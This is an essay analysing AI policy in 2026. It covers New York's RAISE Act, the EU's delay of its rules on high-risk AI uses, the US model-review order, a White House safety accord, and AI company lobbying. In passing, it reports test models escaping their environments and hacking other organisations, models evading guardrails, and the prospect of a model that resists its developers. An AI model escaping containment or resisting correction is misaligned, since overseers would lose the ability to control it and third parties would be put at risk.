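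Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. RAISE is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Developers' duties under the law begin in January 2027, so nobody can yet say how well they work.

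New York, which enacted a frontier law (RAISE) and a chatbot law in the same year, is another case of spillover. The simplest explanation for the timing and content of RAISE is that New York copied California. Hochul could tell companies that they would face nearly the same rules in both states. Lobbying also helped soften the text.

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump issued an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for a federal law that would override many of them. It cited Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a bad state law, but made an exception for laws that protect children. Chatbot laws such as SB 243 were therefore politically safer than SB 53 or RAISE,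 so near-term rules could outlast frontier ones even if the same legislators vote for both.

### Europe postpones the rules on hiring and credit

In the European Union the two kinds of rule clearly separated, and the rules on near-term harms were the ones that fell behind.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with strict duties for risky uses and bans on the worst. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Council's draft already covered general-purpose AI in December 2022, before either of the 2023 warnings, so the warnings didn't introduce the subject. Negotiators settled on a special tier for models with "systemic risk" only in December 2023, and the warnings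 may have contributed to that decision.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's explanatory text mentions harmful bias as well as biological weapons and models that copy themselves, so the rules for these models aren't limited to catastrophic risks.

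High-risk uses, a separate category, include software that sorts job applicants, marks students, scores borrowers or helps the police. Suppliers must check their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and, before selling the system, show that it meets the Act's requirements.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it came into force on 27 July 2026. The dates below combine the new ones in SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* with the Act's original timetable:

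| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

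The rules on hiring and credit were delayed by 16 months, while those on the most capable models became enforceable on schedule, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the official text came out on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline for high-risk uses.

Officials explained the EU's 2026 delay in terms that don't fit the distraction cell, although the dates do. Kayser-Bril's account, in which Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and later helped to weaken the Act, also seems to fit. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as help for companies that have to comply, and the Commission had also argued that the technical standards those companies needed weren't ready. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*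 (2026) points to the language of simplification and protecting competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing the Act.

The difference probably has more to do with who must comply than with which risk officials feared more. The rules on systemic risk apply to a few large developers, most of them American, and several had already signed a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The rules on high-risk uses apply to thousands of European employers, banks and software suppliers, which can complain to their national governments. If fear of extinction had drawn officials away from regulating hiring software, we would expect some sign of staff or money moving to work on extinction risk. The published reasons concern business costs, which would have been just as pressing if nobody had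 signed the 2023 statement.

The EU did act on some near-term harms. The same amendments ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material, from December 2026. The protections the EU weakened were mostly those against biased or careless decisions about jobs, loans and policing. Similarly, Trump dropped the civil rights provisions but signed the Take It Down Act, and the British institute stopped working on bias and took on child abuse. Hardly anyone defends faked nudes, which have a clear victim and culprit, but companies that use biased hiring software will lobby to keep it. Whether a count shows redirection toward near-term harms or distraction from them therefore depends on which of these harms it includes.

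## What did the US government do after the warnings of 2026?

At the start of 2026 the US government had no rule aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models, because Trump had repealed Biden's order and Congress had not replaced it. By December federal officials had reviewed models before release, used export law to end public access to two of them, and collected safety promises from six companies. Congress had also passed a law that makes data centers pay more of their electricity costs. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, gave the year's best-known extinction warning in September, after some of these actions but before others.

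### Officials start vetting models again

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". The government's approach began to change with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. By early May White House officials were weighing an executive order that would give them a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). They had already briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

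Trump signed the order on 2 June. Klare (2026) explains in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the order lets the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then submit those models for government review and fix any flaws before release. Klare attributes the policy change to Mythos, evidence of AI models evading their guardrails, and a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

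The review was voluntary, and a clause in the order rules out reading it as a licensing scheme. But ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from going abroad, to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Anthropic had to withdraw both from public access. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, and said the government had asked it to. Officials cleared a general release on 8 July. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is critical of Trump, but OpenAI's own statement about GPT-5.6 supports its main point.

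This was close to the licence Altman had asked senators for in 2023, though Congress had not passed a statute to create it. The case fits the redirection claim poorly, because that claim assumes officials can police fraud under old laws but need new ones for frontier models. Here officials applied an old export law to a frontier model within two months of its announcement. The model's hacking ability probably made that easier, since national security officials already knew how to handle dangerous tools that an enemy might obtain. A danger that involves no foreign buyer, such as a model that resists its own developers, would fit export law less well.

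The Center for American Progress complains that, without a statute, the government published no standards, companies had no clear route to a court, and a president could use such a power to favour friends or punish enemies. The Center wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

### A resignation with 100 million views

Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, among them Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, puts the number above 1,300.)

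On 10 August, four weeks before Coxon's post, 19 House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for immediate hearings where AI chief executives would testify under oath. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave two reasons, the hacking incidents and the threat of mass unemployment. They called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and warned of "a much larger catastrophe", but did not mention extinction.

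Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and had spent three years in total researching how to train AI models. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

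Two people still at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

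Coxon's post reached far more people than Jan Leike's had in 2024. It drew roughly a hundred times as many views as the one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", though the true ratio is probably somewhat lower because Sharma's figure covers only the first 48 hours. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's as at least the fifth prominent exit or mass statement over safety since 2023. The earlier ones, including Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, made much the same argument, so the argument doesn't explain the size of Coxon's audience. Besides the anger about data centers and the availability cascade that Lichtenberg discusses, the summer's hacks had given the public a recent example of AI out of control.

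### What Congress proposed

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within days dozens of legislators, mostly Democrats but with a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (Lichtenberg and Reuters, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, who had attacked the FTC in 2023 for trying to police AI without permission, now called the risk "scary as hell" and pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. President Trump said on 10 September that he was not concerned.

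The proposals differed a good deal. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, promoted a bill he had written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would make developers build a "kill switch" into any AI system so that a human could shut it down. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went much further and promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Moran, though a sponsor of the kill switch bill, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

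Senators from both parties were also negotiating a safety bill, which Gold expected within a week or so (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). It centered on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the version in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking those steps. Officials would not have to wait until someone was harmed, which would ease one of the main obstacles to enforcement.

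Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, an idea Lieu had also raised in private with the Democratic leadership. Some members disliked it because the committee might intrude on the jurisdiction of existing ones. One senior Democrat, who spoke to Solender anonymously, thought that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions damage the credibility of the people who make them, but still supported a select committee because it "would be a waste" for their own staff to learn a lot about AI when another panel could do it.

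That remark is unusually direct evidence on the distraction claim. Staff time is limited, and at least one committee leader wanted to protect it by sending AI elsewhere. If Congress creates the select committee, the effect on near-term harms will depend on which issues it takes over. If it handled chatbots and fraud as well as extinction risk, the old committees would have less reason to think about any of them.

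House Republican leaders showed no urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Johnson used some of that time for a bill about data centers.

### The bill that was ready

The Ratepayer Protection Act would require states to consider standards that make large data centers, rather than households, pay for the grid upgrades the centers need. The House passed it 417 to 3 on 16 September, eight days after Coxon's post warning of extinction. The timing alone could make the bill look like a response to that warning.

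The Ratepayer Protection Act was well under way before the warning. The House energy committee had approved it by 52 votes to 0 in June, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026), and Jon Husted of Ohio introduced a Senate version on 16 July. *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson 2026) reported that by 22 July the data center industry was complaining about changes to the text. Republicans spent weeks arguing over how to respond to the backlash against data centers before they brought the bill to the floor (Portuondo and Davidson 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). The public reasons Speaker Mike Johnson gave for the bill were family energy costs and the race with China (Speaker Mike Johnson's office 2026, *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act*).

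Those reasons are easy to believe. In a late August poll, 65% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their own community, and the bill's two lead sponsors, one from each party, were both in competitive races. Husted, also in a tight race, faced attacks over his past support for data centers. At most, the warnings could have made a vote on something related to AI more attractive that week. National Journal's *Dems say Husted's data-center bill is toothless. Will it matter?* (2026) raises the possibility that members of both parties were content to show voters any action on AI.

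The Ratepayer Protection Act would have done little, because it had no enforcement provision and states could have considered its standards and then rejected them. Senators blocked it the day after the House vote, and it failed again on 30 September, according to Jones (2026), *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*.

A stronger measure then overtook the House bill. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, had called the House bill useless against rising costs and introduced a tougher one over the summer. In September he and three other senators, one Democrat and two Republicans, put forward the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which combined charges on data centers with faster permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and Trump signed it on 3 December.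 Heinrich's office expects data centers to pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, some $35 billion more than under the old policy, as quoted in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Federal energy regulators have 90 days to propose the detailed rules, according to *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026).

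No bill on frontier models got that far:

| Measure | Aimed at | First public step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of models before release | Frontier models | Executive order, 2 June | Operating, voluntary, terms unpublished |
| Kill switch bill | Loss of control of AI systems | Before the September warnings | Not law |
| Pause on advanced AI | Frontier models | Sanders's announcement after Coxon's post | Not law |
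| Duty of care | Catastrophic risk | Senate talks, in the news by 10 September | Not law |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Electricity bills | Committee vote in June | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
| Affordability and Jobs Act | Electricity bills, slow permits | September, after a related summer bill | Law |
| White House Accord | Frontier models | Signed 29 September | Voluntary, first deadlines on 31 December |

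The date for the kill switch bill is based on the Center for American Progress, which in August described an AI Kill Switch Act as recently introduced. By October, Anthropic was also circulating a draft bill in Congress. Many Democrats had said in September that they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. They won both houses in November and take control in January.

### The White House Accord

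On 29 September Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

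Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the Accord asks each company for four layers of control: technical controls on its models, an internal team that monitors safety, an independent outside auditor, and board oversight of the whole arrangement. Listed companies handle their accounts in a similar way. Managers set controls, internal staff test them, and outside auditors report to a committee of directors. However, a listed company has to follow accounting rules that it did not write, and can face prosecution if it breaks them.

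The original page gave no dates. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the administration's new AI task force began work in October and told the companies to report incidents. After a meeting with the six companies on 3 December, the White House published a timetable. Each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a plan and schedule for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

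The deadlines cover only the start of the work, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former head of the FCC, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start".

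### Does a promise count as frontier oversight?

The Accord counts as frontier oversight if the voluntary tests of Britain's AI Security Institute do, but it is a weaker case. Under the Accord the auditor works for the company and the board committee consists of the company's own directors, whereas in Britain a public body chooses the tests and learns the results. The Accord is also weaker than California's SB 53, which has penalties.

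If a company broke its pledge under the Accord, people outside the company might find out and be able to act. The task force wants incident reports, so officials may learn of a breach. One of the task force's vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who became head of the FTC in 2025, and the agency could probably bring an ordinary deception case against a company that advertised an independent auditor it had never hired.

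Voluntary pledges have also led to rules before. In July 2023 seven companies, four of which later signed the Accord, made non-binding safety commitments to the Biden White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. The administration was drafting its executive order at the time, and the reporting duty followed three months later. The Accord also leaves room for later rules, with a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". But the 2023 order lasted less than 15 months, and Sacks at least seems to regard the work as done.

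### Did a warning about extinction produce a law about electricity?

On 3 December, Trump signed the Affordability and Jobs Act and the White House published the Accord's deadlines. Federal regulators must now write binding rules on who pays for power lines, while companies that build frontier models have a few weeks to hire auditors of their own choosing. If only binding federal measures from after Coxon's post count, the government has acted on a near-term harm and not on catastrophic risk, as the redirection claim predicts.

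The resemblance is mostly a coincidence of timing. Legislators had been working on data center costs since at least June, and voters were angry about them before almost anyone had heard of Coxon. The new law also makes data centers easier to build. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, describes it as a major boost for the AI boom, which is close to the opposite of what Coxon wanted. An official who had been frightened by his post and then turned toward near-term harms would surely have chosen a different policy.

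There is also little sign that the data center bill used up anything a frontier bill needed. House leaders passed it under a fast procedure for measures with broad support, so it took up little floor time. The Senate's duty of care was still under negotiation in mid-September, so the House probably had no finished text to vote on anyway. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, since interest in AI jumped and the bill that went to a vote was the one that already existed.

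New proposals after the warnings targeted frontier models. Legislators who cited Coxon talked about kill switches, a pause, a special session and a new committee rather than fraud or privacy. This is evidence against the redirection claim as an account of what officials want to do once they are alarmed, but the claim may still be right about what they manage to finish. The episode doesn't support the distraction claim either, since the House voted almost unanimously on household electricity bills in the week when extinction was the biggest story in Washington.

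If the period is the whole of 2026, the classification changes again, to spillover, because the federal government did more about both kinds of risk than it had in 2025. The June export controls applied to frontier models and were binding, though temporary (Anthropic was able to release a newer version of Fable in November). Most of the increase in action on frontier AI came before September.

### Which cause did what

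The warnings, the hacking incidents, anger over data centers and the coming elections were all putting pressure on officials at the same time. The easiest way to separate their effects is to look at what was already under way on 7 September.

By then, Mythos had led to the June order, the export controls and the unpublished framework. The hacking incidents had led to the letter from Casar and colleagues and an FTC investigation. Anger over data centers had led to a bill with unanimous support in committee, and the elections gave its sponsors a reason to hurry. Senators voted on the final law more than two weeks after polling day, so a rush to act before the elections can't explain that vote. But they had by then seen data centers become a significant issue in races and ballot measures around the country, and the results may have put some of the same pressure on them as the campaign had.

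The warnings mainly brought more attention, from more people. In August, after the incidents but before Coxon's post, 19 members of Congress, all Democrats, signed a letter asking for hearings. Within three days of his post, dozens of members wanted urgent action, including some Republicans, and Cruz was talking about catastrophic risk on a daytime television show. This is the cleanest before-and-after comparison available from 2026, but it is rough, because the August members had to sign a letter with a specific request, whereas in September they only had to post on social media.

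It is harder to tell whether the warnings or the summer's incidents led to the Accord. Trump had said he was not worried about extinction, so the warnings are unlikely to have persuaded him. They may have made it politically awkward to do nothing, and the signing came three weeks after Coxon's post. The Accord's content suggests that it was a response to the incidents. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes what had gone wrong over the summer, and would be an odd way to summarize a fear that AI might kill everyone. Basu likewise presents the Accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Most likely, the incidents determined what the companies promised and the warnings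 had some influence on when they promised it.

### Employees and chief executives

Critics who call extinction warnings a business tactic have company heads in mind. That explanation is less plausible for Coxon, who gave up his shares in Anthropic as the company was preparing to list on the stock market at a value that could approach $2 trillion. Because his warning cost him money, it is better evidence of sincerity than one that might attract investors. Hubinger and Marks risked their standing with their employer by agreeing with him in public.

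It is weaker evidence that the danger is real. People who join a safety team are more likely than others to have been worried already, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their position inside the company also did not lead them to an unusual estimate. Hubinger's figure of over 10% is close to the 10% that the typical respondent gave in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, when asked about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Nolan makes the same comparison.

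The most valuable part of the warnings was about the companies. An outsider can't easily judge Hubinger's probability, but an official can ask Anthropic whether it has a plan for aligning superintelligence and read the answer. A committee could also call witnesses to test Coxon's claim that colleagues understood the danger and raced anyway. Executives rarely volunteer such things. When they do put the risk in writing, they may have a legal reason, since a company that sells shares must tell investors about the dangers. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning protects the company from later lawsuits, so including it would have been prudent whether or not its directors were worried.

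September 2026 is poor evidence on whether company heads' warnings move governments, because the legislators who spoke up in the first three days were responding to employees. Amodei's long essay on AI's dangers in January and OpenAI's requests for regulation over the years had led to nothing comparable in Congress. Amodei and Altman called for slower development days after Coxon's post, joining an argument that their own staff had started.

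## Did company lobbying weaken frontier rules more than divided attention did?

According to the redirection claim, frontier rules have progressed slowly because officials are working on harms they can already police. A simpler explanation is that the companies opposed the rules. On this view, executives warn about extinction in public but resist binding duties when a particular law comes up, and they often get their way however much attention officials have to spare.

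### Three ways a warning could pay

Critics who call the warnings self-interested can mean at least three things, and each predicts different behaviour in private.

AI companies' warnings of catastrophe may be marketing. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The story flatters the industry by implying that AI is dangerous because its makers are geniuses. Bristow and colleagues add that such talk helps companies recruit, because it makes the work sound important. If the warnings serve only these purposes, a company gains by giving them and has no reason to support any law. Ball also suspects that the executives have come to believe their own story, so the warnings could be marketing without being lies.

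Companies may also warn of catastrophic risk to shut out competitors, by inviting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If so, we would expect them to lobby for strict licensing that covers small firms too.

Alternatively, warnings may help companies delay regulation. A company that has asked for regulation can oppose a particular bill by saying that some other body should act or that a better bill is coming. If companies are using warnings this way, we would expect them to favour distant or voluntary rules and resist those closest to passing.

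### OpenAI in Brussels

The best-documented gap between a company's public and private positions concerns the EU's AI Act. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman toured world capitals calling for global AI regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on records that the European Commission released under freedom-of-information rules. They include a September 2022 white paper in which OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models should stay out of the Act's high-risk category. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of the model that came before ChatGPT.

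OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights.

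Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, so nobody can say how much of this was due to OpenAI. The charge of hypocrisy is also weaker because OpenAI sent the white paper two months before it launched ChatGPT and eight months before Altman signed the extinction statement. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views.

This lobbying targeted the high-risk rules, which deal mostly with near-term harms. OpenAI supported the separate category for powerful general models that legislators added late, a forerunner of the EU's frontier rules. The episode is therefore good evidence for critics who say that companies would rather discuss future systems than accept duties on present ones, but poor evidence that lobbying held back frontier oversight.

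### SB 1047 and the federal alternative

California's SB 1047 is a better test because it dealt with catastrophic risk and nearly became law. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models because they affect national security, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier, and Congress was nowhere near creating one. As the buying-time version predicts, OpenAI supported distant federal rules while opposing a state bill that was close to becoming law.

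In July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency from the bill and to limit the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. Wiener accepted much of this, and in August Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", while admitting that it wasn't certain. The power to act before harm occurs is central to frontier oversight, so Anthropic's changes weakened an important part of the bill.

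Amodei gave his own account in an early December 2026 post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) printed in full. He wrote that Anthropic soon concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that all the large companies hated the bill far more than most legislation. (He did not count Anthropic, with about 500 employees, as large.) He drafted alternative versions and tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition, which he thinks nearly worked. He says one investor made Mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

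Amodei was defending his company's record, so his account deserves some caution, but it is unusually direct testimony from inside the industry that company opposition decided the bill's fate. He describes similar influence on SB 53, the law that replaced it. He says Anthropic had worked on a stronger draft, but the bill's authors weakened the final text so that at least one other large company would stay neutral.

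### The fight over state laws

By 2025 the argument had moved to preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. In March OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of the growing number of state bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September.

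The main federal proposal on frontier models began as a House draft in June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a 269-page text from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act.

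People who wanted frontier rules were divided over the proposal. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called its override of state laws a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by those laws into a federal maximum. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) judged the proposal the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but thought the override made it do more harm than good as written. Anthropic took a similar public position in June, asking Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting*.

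OpenAI's support for regulation appeared to harden in September 2026, in the days after Jacob Coxon's warning. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the country needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The company asked for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. These requests are much closer to frontier oversight than the voluntary partnership of 2025, but they do not include the power to stop a release, which Altman had wanted in 2023. OpenAI also had a reason to sound cooperative, because on 9 September Josh Hawley had sent Altman 16 questions about the July break-in, accusing the company of being "reckless".

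### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft is especially revealing in this dispute because it shows what law the company most associated with safety would write if legislators let it.

The draft would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control.

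In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) finds the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Bullock expects them to compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available". To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research.

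Both texts would override frontier laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Like Trump's December 2025 order, both would leave state child-safety laws alone. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If Congress passed either one, the loss of frontier rules while chatbot rules survived would look like redirection in a count of state laws, even though no official had turned from catastrophic risk to near-term harms.

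Anthropic's critics were furious, and Gold (2026) described the company as on the defensive in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that by 20 October the company had promised changes. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the company would rewrite that part. He said the threshold came from California law, and he defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is open to abuse. He compared that role to how courts deal with urgent workplace dangers.

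Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence at length and rejects most of it. He points out that even workplace-safety law lets officials get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thinks the government should be able to stop a frontier model first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI mistakes would be permanent.

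Amodei later defended the court requirement by arguing that an agency has to do rigorous work if it must justify its decisions to a judge, but can become careless about what it approves if it is free to block any model. This is plausible for agencies in general. But an imminent AI catastrophe would be even harder to prove in court than the harm in the LabMD case, which the FTC lost.

Amodei admitted that the override was too broad and that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill. He also said he hadn't read it. 凤凰网 reports that he insisted Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in public. That wasn't true of this document, at least on preemption, since the company's own lobbyist agreed that the wording went further than its public framework. The mistake may have been honest, as Amodei says, but it favoured the company, which would have faced one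 federal regulator with little power to block its models.

| Measure | Company | What it asked for in public | What it sought on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI | Global regulation (2023) | Keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category (2022) |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI | A federal licensing agency (2023) | Opposed the bill and said Washington should act (2024) |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Compulsory tests before release (2023) | Less enforcement before harm, then cautious support (2024) |
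| State AI laws | OpenAI | One light-touch federal framework (2025) | Relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation (2025) |
| Federal frontier bill | Anthropic | No override without a rigorous federal law (June 2026) | Override of state frontier laws, with a court order needed to block a model (October 2026) |

In four of the five rows, the company wanted something weaker than it had recommended in public, or more distant from the legislators it was lobbying. The exception is OpenAI in 2025, when its public and private requests were equally light. The buying-time version explains OpenAI's record best. The idea that companies want strict rules to shut out competitors does worst, because SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models and the large companies fought it anyway. Self-certified evaluators would also make compliance cheaper, which would lower the barrier to competitors.

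### How much influence, and how much money

There is still little research on the industry's influence over AI policy. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies get the policies they want. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering which problems officials consider), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. These are counts of what experts worry about, so they cannot show that influence changed any particular law. The most common worry, agenda-setting, is also the mechanism in the distraction claim.

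Company disclosures to Congress show that federal lobbying spending by OpenAI and Anthropic grew rapidly from a low base. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 to slightly more than $3 million over the same years. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though on many subjects besides AI. The totals combine lobbying for and against rules, and they exclude spending in state capitals and on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

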